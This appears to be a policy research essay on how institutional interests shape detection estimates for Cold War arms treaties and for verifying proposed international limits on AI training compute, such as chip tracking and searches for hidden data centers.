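The study also describes a gentler kind of influence. Policy officials mostly wanted help carrying out their plans, and they gave better access to analysts who provided it. Part of the analysts' job was to help persuade the allies that the Soviet missile threat was growing. Some analysts came to feel personally responsible for the policy's success.

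Under President Carter, CIA analysts doubted that the allies would accept the missiles. This infuriated an official on the National Security Council staff, who was hearing the opposite from European leaders. The study reports that the analysts kept their doubts but "expressed them less frequently". They turned out to be too pessimistic, and the missiles arrived in West Germany and Britain in November 1983. If they had been right, Washington would have missed a useful warning because they spoke up less often.

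The study concludes that the analysts kept their integrity, and that senior CIA officials held firm when the Pentagon tried to change or suppress their views. This is the CIA's side of the story, written by the agency's in-house research center from more than 20 interviews, with a subtitle that calls the episode a "policy success." The episode also concerned deploying missiles rather than ratifying a treaty. Still, officials who could delay a paper before a NATO meeting could do the same before a Senate hearing.

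### A model of an interested adviser

If senators know that an adviser has an interest, they can discount the advice. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a decision maker can still learn from such an adviser. Their model has a well-informed adviser and a decision maker who want somewhat different things. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the decision maker can't check it.

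Suppose the right amount to spend on monitoring a treaty is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $1 billion. The director of an intelligence agency knows the amount, but the Senate committee doesn't. The committee wants to provide exactly that amount, while the director wants $100 million more, a bias of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount it wants and the amount the committee provides, so doubling the difference quadruples the loss.

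The director can't credibly name the exact amount. If the committee believed the director's figures, the director would add $100 million to each. If the committee then learned to subtract $100 million, the director would add $200 million, and so on without end.

A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the director says only whether the right amount is below or above $300 million, and the committee then provides the middle of the range, which is $150 million for "below" and $650 million for "above". If the right amount is exactly $300 million, the director wants $400 million, which is $250 million away from either sum, so the director has no reason to prefer one answer. If the right amount is lower, the director prefers $150 million, and if it is higher, $650 million, so the director never gains by lying.

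Other dividing lines fail. If the line were at $500 million, the committee would provide either $250 million or $750 million. A director who needed $450 million would want $550 million, which is closer to $750 million, and would say "above". From the equation that Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, gives for the general case, the only workable line between two ranges is:

0.5 − 2 × bias

A bias of 0.1 puts the line between low and high need at 0.3. The director can then credibly distinguish at most two ranges of need, compared with three when the bias is 0.05. When the bias reaches 0.25, the line falls to zero and the committee learns nothing from the advice. At that bias, even a director who needs no money wants $250 million, which is as close to the $500 million the committee would provide without advice as it is to zero. The director therefore can't credibly report a low need, however low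 it is.

The committee learns more from "below," which narrows the right amount to a range of $300 million, than from "above," which leaves a range of $700 million. So the director's answer is more informative when it goes against the agency's interest. This is a good reason to take notice when a treaty's supporter admits a weakness in the monitoring, or when an opponent such as Barry Goldwater accepts that SALT II could be verified.

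The director gains nothing from the bias. The committee allows for it and provides $500 million on average, which is what it should spend on average. The only effect is that individual decisions are less accurate, which hurts the director too.

Wolitzky notes that in a simple choice between yes and no, an adviser who wants the same decision whatever the facts cannot inform anyone by assertion alone. A senator who would vote against a treaty at any detection probability can still persuade colleagues by showing them evidence, but they should ignore the senator's unsupported claims.

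### Consulting two advisers

The committee could also ask someone with the opposite interest. Krishna and Morgan, in *A model of expertise* (2001), studied a decision maker who hears two experts in turn. They found that consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, because each has a reason to correct the other's exaggeration. With opposite biases, a longer debate that allows rebuttal may bring out the whole truth, since the rebuttal stops the second expert from overcorrecting.

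By this reasoning, the committee would learn no more from three agencies that all want larger monitoring budgets than from one. It would learn more by hearing from both the CIA and an office that would have to give up money to pay for the satellites.

In another arrangement from Wolitzky's lecture, two advisers report separately, and the decision maker does something they both dislike if their reports differ. Honesty is then the safest course for each adviser, provided the other is honest too. This is hard to apply to a treaty vote, because if the Senate rejected the treaty whenever its advisers disagreed, an adviser who opposed the treaty could defeat it by disagreeing.

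The model assumes that the adviser knows the truth, but the agencies that disagreed over the SS-20 were all partly guessing. Two honest advisers can contradict each other when they are guessing, so the committee can't treat the contradiction as a sign of bad faith. The model also assumes that the committee knows exactly how biased the adviser is. Senators who misjudge that bias will be misled or will reject good advice.

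Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. The Intelligence Committee can read the documents behind an estimate, as it did at length for the INF Treaty. It also deals with the same agencies every year, so if an agency slants one estimate, the committee may trust its next one less.

### An experiment with forensic psychologists

Crawford and Sobel's adviser slants the advice on purpose, but experts can also slant their judgments without meaning to, as Murrie and colleagues (2013) found in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same sex offenders from case files. They randomly led some to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense.

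According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts first took free training in two standard tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and the Static-99, which estimates the risk of reoffending. Three weeks later, each expert spent 15 minutes discussing the case with a lawyer who posed as a member of one side's legal team. Only four experts guessed that the case was fake.

On the three main files, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored offenders about three points higher on the 40-point psychopathy checklist. In 29 percent of all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher than the defense's did. Ordinary measurement error should produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3 percent of the time. The effect on the Static-99 was smaller.

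The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations, so the gap between the two groups' average scores was 85 percent of the typical spread among experts on the same side. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the side made no difference.

In real trials, lawyers might get these results by hiring experts who already agree with them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, point out that random assignment rules this out in the experiment. Such selection probably adds to the effect outside the laboratory. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that those more strongly opposed to the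 death penalty were more willing to work for the defense in capital cases.

The forensic experts did not notice their own bias. When Murrie and Boccaccini showed them the results and asked who was most vulnerable to bias, public employees named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones. The CIA study found that, as far as its author knew, no analyst thought politics had tainted the work. That finding is less reassuring because the forensic experts would have said the same about their own work.

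### How far the experiment applies to intelligence

A later experiment had more mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people trained in legal psychology to assess a child's statement about sexual abuse. They told each participant that they were working for the defense, for a lawyer supporting the prosecution, or for the court. The assigned side had no significant effect on how credible participants rated the statement, but those working for the defense emphasized evidence against it more than those on the prosecution side did. A structured method of weighing hypotheses, designed for intelligence analysts, did not significantly reduce this difference.

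Participants did the task online for a few euros, and more than half were still students, so the experiment may have understated a real employer's influence. Still, its result resembles what happened in the treaty debates, where people who largely agreed about what sensors could do often stressed different parts of the evidence.

The bias could be weaker or stronger in intelligence analysts than in hired experts. Colleagues and rival agencies review analysts' work, which should catch some of it. But an analyst may work for the same agency for 20 years, which is a much stronger tie than a 15-minute talk with a lawyer. Nobody has randomly assigned analysts to the CIA or the Pentagon and compared their missile counts, so the 0.85 figure can't be applied to them.

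The pattern across tasks probably applies to arms control too. The side experts were assigned to mattered more on the psychopathy checklist, which depends more on their judgment. Otzipka and Volbert also cite earlier work in which experts favored their own side mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. In arms control, this suggests little bias in counts of missile silos, which satellites can photograph, and more in estimates of missiles in storage. The agencies' disagreements over the INF Treaty and START were mostly about missiles they couldn't see, but unbiased analysts would also disagree most about those.

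### What moves Senate votes

Senators consider who supports a treaty as well as the detection estimates. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue that dovish presidents have a credibility gap when they try to get arms treaties ratified. Senators learn little from a dove's support, because a dove might support even a weak treaty, whereas a hawk's support suggests that the treaty is sound. In much the same way, the committee learns more from the director's "below" than from "above".

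A dovish president can close the gap by winning endorsements from well-informed legislators. In Kreps and colleagues' formal model, such a president can also offer side payments, meaning concessions on other matters in return for support. Sam Nunn asked for one in 1979, a larger defense budget in exchange for backing SALT II. Senators can raise the same doubts about verification for different ends. A senator like Nunn may drop them once the president makes the concession, while a senator like Jake Garn wants the treaty to fail.

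The votes fit this theory fairly well. Ronald Reagan, a hawk, easily won approval of the INF Treaty despite his agencies' disagreement over the SS-20s, while Bill Clinton lost the test ban vote. According to the Arms Control Association, the test ban's supporters knew from the start that they would need several internationalist Republicans to bring others along. But by the end of the first day of debate, Richard Lugar, Chuck Hagel, Pete Domenici and John Warner had all come out against it. Supporters did better with the press. Kimball's pro-treaty coalition counted more than 120 newspaper editorials for the treaty and fewer than 10 against.

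Party could explain the same votes more simply. Nearly all Democratic senators supported the INF Treaty under Reagan and the test ban under Clinton. A Republican president who signs an arms treaty can therefore start with most of the Democrats and add Republicans who vote out of loyalty, while a Democratic president has to win over Republicans who lack that loyalty. Because the hawkish presidents in these cases were Republicans, we can't separate the effect of reputation from that of party using only a handful of votes. The treaties also differed, since giving up nuclear testing permanently is a bigger step than giving up one class of missile.

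A better detection estimate would probably have changed only a few votes. But a few votes can decide the outcome when a treaty is close to the 67 it needs, so each side works hard on the estimate.

### Were the estimates sincere?

Arguably, most of these estimates were sincere and differed because the evidence was thin. Reasonable analysts could disagree about SS-20 reloads, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's director reportedly stood by a figure that was inconvenient for the administration he served.

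Interests also predict some positions badly. When the agencies split over Soviet testing in 1987, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought a violation likely and the Energy Department, which ran the weapons laboratories, did not. If each had followed its institutional interest, their positions would have been reversed. Part of the reason may be that presidential appointees ran the arms control agency, but an expert from the Livermore weapons laboratory also testified that the Soviets seemed to be observing the limit.

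Later evidence provides a rough check for bias, because honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, whatever the estimator wanted. The Defense Intelligence Agency's figure for the SS-20s and the former defense secretaries' warning about cavities were both probably too high, which favored the estimators' side. But Garwin, who supported the test ban, was too cautious about the monitoring network, which hurt his own case. These are only a few estimates, and they are the ones people fought over, so they can't show how common bias was.

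Most of the experts in the forensic experiment were presumably sincere too, so sincerity seems to be the wrong thing to test for. An analyst in 1988 had to make some assumption about SS-20 reloads. Pentagon officials had spent ten years planning against the missile, while the State Department had helped to negotiate the treaty, so different assumptions may have seemed natural in the two departments.

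## Detection estimates for AI agreements and the interests behind them

The Senate has no AI treaty to vote on yet, but researchers have begun to estimate whether governments could catch each other violating one. Most work outside government and without secret intelligence. They also have to guess what the treaty would forbid.

### What an agreement might limit

A company trains an advanced AI model by running an enormous calculation on thousands of specialized chips, usually in a data center. Most treaty proposals focus on the chips because governments can count and inspect them, whereas data and algorithms are much harder to control.

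An agreement could cap the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It could require governments to declare their large data centers, so that an undeclared one would be a violation. It could also restrict what the chips in declared data centers do, for example by letting companies run existing models but not train bigger ones.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which include numerical limits. The strictest is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the treaty, which is designed to halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current applications. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion) operations. Monitoring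 would start at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which researchers use as a unit of computing power. Of the other three proposals, one would ban runs above 10^25 operations and two would ban runs above 10^27.

Some possible rules have nothing to do with quantity. One sample rule in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would require developers to keep their models' step-by-step reasoning open to monitoring, and counting chips would not show whether they had complied.

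Governments have not agreed to anything this specific. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. They included France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States and China did not sign, according to the list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories described progress on verification as urgent, but the developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no limit on training runs or chips. The French group CeSIA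 complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

Three weeks later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails", including human control of AI and checks on developers by independent experts. It doesn't propose a limit on computing either.

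In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies called for something closer to arms control. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say how much they wanted development to slow. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

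A detection probability requires a stated violation, its size, a time limit and an evasion scenario. None of these initiatives supplies them, so researchers have had to choose their own.

### Grades without probabilities

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) graded the feasibility of dozens of monitoring methods as high, medium or low. They rated satellite photography, thermal imaging, human spies and physical inspections as high, and searching for data centers by their electricity use as medium.

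Scher and Thiergart's grades look like those the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published for SALT II, but they describe how ready the technology for a method is, not the chance of catching a cheater. "High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle to using the method. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing technology within a year.

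Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites would find every data center that matters. They note that satellites may struggle to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, and think a government could probably hide a site with 5,000 AI chips. Such a site would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, and a government could divide a large training run among many such sites. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. Supporters and opponents of a treaty could both quote them accurately, because they grade satellites "high" but doubt that satellites would find small sites.

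Overall, they judge that verification of many AI agreements is "likely feasible", even if governments need it very soon. But they say most of the methods would take years of research, and they have low confidence in most of the grades, which they call quick and preliminary.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses whether governments could verify several kinds of agreement today, and whether they could after five years of serious effort. For rules on the computations that data centers perform, the answers were "No" today and "Yes" after five years. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they were "Very limited" and "Limited".

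That "Yes" could mean a 70 percent or a 99 percent chance of detection. Harack and colleagues mainly asked whether a workable system could exist, a sensible question at this stage. But a senator could not use their answer to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) seems more optimistic. It describes the amount of computing, and how it is split between training and running models, as verifiable today or in the near future. Harack and colleagues might agree about the near future, but apparently not about today.

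The chance of detection also depends on who is cheating. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist studied developers who split up their computing jobs to avoid regulation. Their detection method depends on what cloud computing providers can observe about their customers. It may work well against a company renting chips, but a government that owns a secret data center has no provider to report it.

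### Searching for hidden data centers

Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to giving a numerical estimate. They divide verification into watching the chips inspectors already know about, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that a country has hidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips will become impractical before the other two tasks do, because a smaller data center looks more like an ordinary building.

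The main sign of a large data center is its cooling equipment. A data center with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs a large cooling plant, which looks odd on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think that monitors could find most unconcealed sites down to about 10,000 H100s. If a government hides its sites, they cannot rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

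The figure for unconcealed sites rests partly on a test by researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small number, and a program that could spot half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

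A much larger body of evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that maps AI data centers using permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite earlier Epoch figures, in which the share was 15 percent of the most advanced AI chips. The two percentages may not be strictly comparable, but coverage seems to have improved quickly.

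It's hard to say whether the 46 percent overstates or understates the chance of finding a secret data center. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, so a more thorough search would find more. But Epoch AI also benefits from news reports and public records, which a government hiding a data center would try to prevent.

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. That threshold is ten times the size at which Clymer's program began to fail. Epoch was referring to sites that no news report, rumor or database mentions. An image program can find sites without such mentions, but somebody has to run it over an entire country and investigate the false alarms.

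Researchers can also count missing chips instead of looking for buildings. According to the Epoch figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, manufacturers had produced 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and Epoch could link 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

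Jesse Helms used similar subtraction when he charged that the Soviets were hiding SS-20s. The missing items might be in a secret warehouse, or the estimate might be wrong. Chip production is probably easier to estimate than Soviet missile production was, because so few companies are involved. But a 1 percent error in the total would be about 200,000 chips, enough for a very large secret data center.

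If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That would make the search more manageable, though the Senate would have to vote before anyone knew its results.

There is much less evidence on deliberate concealment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that several methods, including inspections of suspected sites, would have difficulty finding data centers that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (September 2026) noted that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable underwater data centers would be.

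| Source | Estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Satellites "high" in feasibility, but a state could probably hide 5,000 chips | Judgment, with some arithmetic on power use |
| Harack and colleagues | Rules on data center computing: "No" today, "Yes" after five years | Judgment; partly analogy for some other kinds of agreement |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Most unconcealed sites detectable down to about 10,000 H100s | One measured test, plus reasoning about cooling |
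| Koopmanschap and Barten | Concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s possible | Judgment |
| Epoch AI | Database covers 46% of AI computing capacity | Measurement, divided by an estimated total |

All the measurements are of data centers that nobody was known to be hiding. A treaty's opponents would ask mainly about hidden data centers, and the estimates for those are judgments.

### How many chips would matter?

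Paul Nitze's standard of effective verification depends on how large a violation must be to matter. The Joint Chiefs would not give the Senate such a number for START, even though strategists had decades of practice comparing nuclear forces.

The four AI proposals with numerical limits differ by a factor of 1,000 in the size of training run they would ban. So their proponents could agree completely about what satellites can see and still reach opposite conclusions about whether a treaty is verifiable.

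A rough calculation shows why. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a little less than half the advertised maximum for an H100, it would perform about 1.3 × 10^22 in a year. The table shows how many such chips a country would need to reach each limit within a year, assuming, as Koopmanschap and Barten do, that each chip uses about one kilowatt.

| Size of training run | Chips needed for one year | Power needed |
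|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 80 | 0.08 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | 800 | 0.8 megawatts |
| 10^27 operations | 79,000 | 79 megawatts |

A single site big enough for the largest run would be well above the 10-megawatt line, so monitors would have a good chance of finding it if nobody concealed it. A site for either of the smaller runs would be far below the line. An advocate of a ban at 10^27 can therefore promise much better detection with the same satellites than an advocate of a ban at 10^25.

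The deadline for detection also matters. A hidden site with 10,000 of these chips would complete a run of 10^25 operations in about a month. Monitors who would probably find the site within a year could easily find it after the run had finished.

The number of chips needed to train a given model is also falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. It is as if the number of hidden missiles needed to upset the nuclear balance fell by two-thirds every year.

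If training methods keep improving threefold each year, then in just under two years a country will need fewer than 10,000 chips to match a model that now takes a year to train on 79,000. Chips are improving too, and Scher and Thiergart put the rate at about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. Together, these improvements would bring the power needed below 10 megawatts in about 16 months.

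Both rates are estimates from 2024, and the true rates could now be quite different. If methods improve only twofold a year, the number of chips takes three years to fall below 10,000, and if they improve tenfold a year, it takes about 11 months. The faster case is plausible. *Pacing the Frontier* reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and Scher and Thiergart warned that such automation could make training methods improve faster.

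Governments could respond by lowering the treaty's limit every year, but they would then be looking for smaller and smaller sites, which could fit in more and more ordinary buildings.

This argument is weaker if what matters is having the best AI. Better methods help everyone, so a country with a million chips in the open can still build more capable models than a cheater with 9,000 in hiding, and the size of a significant violation may not fall much. That lead is less reassuring under an agreement that stops everyone from building more capable models, because the countries that comply would stop advancing while the cheater caught up. A lead also doesn't help if the danger comes from reaching a particular level of ability, whoever gets there first. Governments could try to slow the improvement in methods by restricting research, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of such restrictions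 to future work.

Training runs are also only a rough guide to danger. Scher and Thiergart point out that a developer might create a risk by modifying or simply running an existing model, and either can take far less computing than the original training. A limit on large training runs could be perfectly verifiable and still miss these cases.

Nitze's standard also requires detection in time to deny the cheater the benefit. A trained model is a set of computer files, so it can be copied much faster than an SS-20 missile could be. If inspectors find the data center after the training run ends, the cheating government may already have copies elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten do not try to specify what response would follow detection.

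However good the measurements become, someone will have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. When governments argued over the number of inspections in the 1963 test ban talks, the numbers they proposed were political judgments about acceptable uncertainty rather than seismologists' findings, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

### Who gains from these estimates

MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work describes the institute's view that building powerful AI under current conditions "most likely kills everyone on Earth". MIRI therefore has an unusually clear interest in governments believing they could verify a halt, since they would otherwise have less reason to negotiate one.

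MIRI can also gain from pessimistic detection estimates. If satellites can't find small data centers, governments have a stronger reason to accept the strict chip tracking in MIRI's draft treaty. Scher and Thiergart's confidence in verification as a whole and their doubts about satellites therefore both suit the institute's policy. That doesn't make either view wrong, and anyone can check their arithmetic on how much electricity 5,000 chips would use.

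Koopmanschap and Barten wrote for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. They found that hidden chips become harder to detect as the limit falls. That is awkward for anyone who wants a treaty, so it is more credible coming from them. But the finding could also support an argument for acting soon, before the search becomes hopeless.

Verification researchers need funding. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the problem as urgent and neglected. A GovAI fellowship paid for the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and the underwater study was part of an AI governance program run by Arcadia Impact. The researchers disclosed these arrangements, and there is no sign that the sponsors asked for particular results.

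A new research field benefits most from concluding that governments can't verify an agreement today but could after several years of serious effort. There would be little need for more research if verification were already easy, and little point if it were impossible. Harack and colleagues concluded something close to this about data centers. The intelligence chiefs had given Robert Dole much the same answer about the INF Treaty. Both answers may be correct, though they also helped the people who gave them.

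The field is also small, so its estimates are not independent. Aaron Scher helped write MIRI's grades and draft treaty and is one of Ben Harack's coauthors. Scher and Thiergart thank Harack, Mauricio Baker and Josh Clymer for discussion or feedback. Koopmanschap and Barten borrowed part of their framework from MIRI's draft treaty and used Clymer's test. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* thanks Scher, Harack and Baker.

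This is normal in a new subject, and the feedback probably caught mistakes. But four papers from this circle are weaker evidence than four separate investigations would be. No senator has yet had a reason to attack these estimates as Helms did, because there is no treaty to defeat.

AI developers have conflicting interests. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees say that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A limit that governments could verify would let a company slow down without falling behind, so the signatories have reason to hope the tools will work. Some may also have a less noble reason, since a cap on training could protect the leading companies from rivals trying to catch up, but this is an inference, and nothing in the statement suggests it.

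Employees' views can also differ from their company's. Meta AI's chief scientist and a Google vice president signed the July statement, but neither Meta nor Google is on the Dutch government's list of companies that signed the Paris Call. A company that opposes limits would gain from a low detection estimate, because it could argue that foreign rivals would cheat while it obeyed the rules.

The remaining groups' interests are inferences from their circumstances and the nuclear record. Chip makers would lose sales under a strict limit, so a low detection estimate would suit them. A company that sold chips with built-in monitoring might prefer a high one. As with nuclear treaties, intelligence agencies would have reason to ask for a larger budget and avoid giving a specific percentage.

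A government can argue that satellites are good enough if it wants to keep inspectors out, or that even inspectors would fail if it doesn't want an agreement at all. During the INF and START talks, the United States wanted to inspect Soviet sites but protect its own. Most major powers could face the same conflict over AI, since their armed forces and intelligence agencies may use the same kinds of chips as AI companies do.

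### What the pessimistic assumptions cover

Several of these researchers have a good reply to the charge that they make verification look easy. Harack and colleagues deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions, so a verification system that works under them should also work under easier conditions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that rapid progress in algorithms could greatly increase what a given number of chips can do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work.

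Scher and Thiergart also assumed that the cheater would be a well-resourced government. Someone who only wanted to win support for a treaty would have assumed a less capable cheater.

However, the researchers are more optimistic about the governments doing the verifying. In their grading, Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they call their assumptions "very optimistic". Harack and colleagues' "Yes" depends on five years of serious effort. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a system of inspectors, cameras and chip tracking as technically sufficient and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections.

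Those objections greatly weakened verification in the nuclear treaties. In the START talks, for example, American negotiators gave up monitors at Soviet rocket motor plants in exchange for concessions on bombers. A detection estimate based on the best system engineers could build may be much too high for the system two suspicious governments would agree to.

The pessimistic assumptions also don't give the probability that a proposed system would catch a violation, though they make the system more likely to keep working as technology changes.

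### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The analogy has one solid foundation. *If you can't trust, then verify* traces the analogy to the idea that governments can control most of the danger by tracking a single scarce resource: uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons, and chips for AI. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. They think no country could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today. In this respect, monitors of an AI agreement would have an easier job than the analysts who tried to count SS-20s.

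In other ways, analysts would have a harder job with an AI agreement than with an arms treaty. By the 1980s, American analysts had watched Soviet missile and nuclear tests for decades and still could not agree on the nuclear yields. The main AI estimates do not draw on any case of a government trying to hide a data center, so nobody knows how well the methods would work against a competent cheater.

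Finding a data center would also be much weaker evidence of a violation than finding a banned missile. Data centers have many legal uses, and AI accounted for less than a fifth of their electricity use in 2024, according to figures Scher and Thiergart cite. Unless the treaty requires countries to declare every data center, inspectors who find one would still have to learn whether it contains AI chips and what those chips are doing.

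Outside observers can't reliably see what computations a country is running. Harack and colleagues think spying and satellites are of limited use for checking rules on computation, and that governments would have to cooperate. They propose special monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data center that could check a country's records without exposing its secrets. Nobody has yet shown that such a system works between rival powers.

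Private companies hold much of the evidence needed to verify an AI agreement, because they own many of the chips and keep the records of how they use them. In the Cold War, the missiles and test sites belonged to governments, which could open them to inspectors if they chose. According to the administration, START let Russian inspectors visit a private American firm only if the firm agreed. If an AI treaty had the same rule, companies could refuse inspections at some of the most important sites.

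Private ownership makes outside checks easier, though. Companies publish some information about their chips and data centers, and they need permits to build. Outsiders such as Epoch AI can therefore make their own estimates and explain the errors in them. In 1988, the public could do little to check the Defense Intelligence Agency's figure for the SS-20.

The technology is also changing much faster than nuclear weapons did. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart predicted that developers would be able to train large models across scattered sites. In February 2025, Clark reported in *Import AI 398* that Google DeepMind had found a way for such training to use communication links 100 times more efficiently. This made it less safe to assume that a large training run needs a large building.

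An AI detection estimate could be out of date before the Senate votes on it. The test ban changed more slowly as a subject, and the National Academies were considering much the same bombs and rocks when they reviewed it in 2002 and again in 2012. The Senate approved the INF Treaty less than six months after the signing, which is quick for an arms treaty. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the number of chips needed for a given model would fall by about 40 percent in that time.

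## Ways to make an estimate harder to bend

Good procedures can make it harder for officials and advocates to choose whichever threshold, cheating scenario or panel of experts gives the answer they want. They can't make up for missing evidence, such as evidence about how well a government could hide a data center. The Senate and the intelligence agencies tried several procedures for estimates about Soviet weapons, with mixed results.

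### Setting the threshold first

The Intelligence Committee wanted the military to say how much cheating would matter before the agencies estimated how much they could detect. Otherwise, the military could fit its answer to what the agencies would miss. For START, the Joint Chiefs declined to give a number.

The agencies could get around a refusal by estimating the chance of detecting violations of several sizes, such as 5, 40 and 200 hidden missiles. Senators could then apply their own thresholds, and nobody could make the estimate look better by picking a convenient size. The agencies might resist, since critics would have three numbers to quote instead of one.

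Even a threshold set early can be self-serving. A general who wants the treaty can set it high, and one who wants more weapons can set it low, so senators need the reasoning as well as the number. On START, the Joint Staff told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that cheating with bombers posed little risk because they fly too slowly to be very useful in a surprise attack. It also admitted that it cared more about keeping American sea-launched cruise missiles than about facing Russian ones. Senators could argue with both statements, but not with a general assurance that cheating would have minimal significance.

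### Cheating schemes from outsiders

The SS-19 missile and the long range of the SS-N-8 had both surprised American intelligence. To reduce such surprises, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence proposed in 1979 that outside experts devise schemes for cheating, knowing only as much about American methods as the Soviets probably did. Analysts would then work out the "warning signs" each scheme would produce and watch for them. The committee also wanted analysts to study Soviet negotiating tactics for hints about weapons Moscow was trying to protect.

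The limited briefing guards against making monitoring look too weak or too strong. Someone who knows every gap in American coverage can design a scheme that no real cheater would think of, while the people who run the monitoring system may think mainly of the schemes they built it to catch.

However, the agencies have to guess what the cheater knows, and a spy may have told it more than they realize. An official who wants to block a treaty could also commission dozens of ingenious cheating schemes and present them without saying how likely each one is. The START review partly dealt with this problem by comparing schemes for overloading missiles on their feasibility, their benefit to the cheater and their chance of detection, although the intelligence agencies had written those schemes themselves.

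### Dissent in joint estimates

A recorded dissent shows senators how far apart the agencies are, while a compromise figure, such as the draft's 950 SS-20s, hides the gap. In 1992 the Intelligence Committee said it was especially pleased that the START estimate openly discussed the agencies' differences.

Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* shows that dissents are not always more accurate than the joint estimate. In June 1961, the joint estimate allowed for up to 400 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1964. The Air Force expected up to 1,150 by mid-1965, while Army and Navy intelligence consistently gave lower figures than the CIA. The Soviets had 209 in both years. A senator who relied on the Air Force's upper figure would have overestimated the Soviet force by a factor of more than five.

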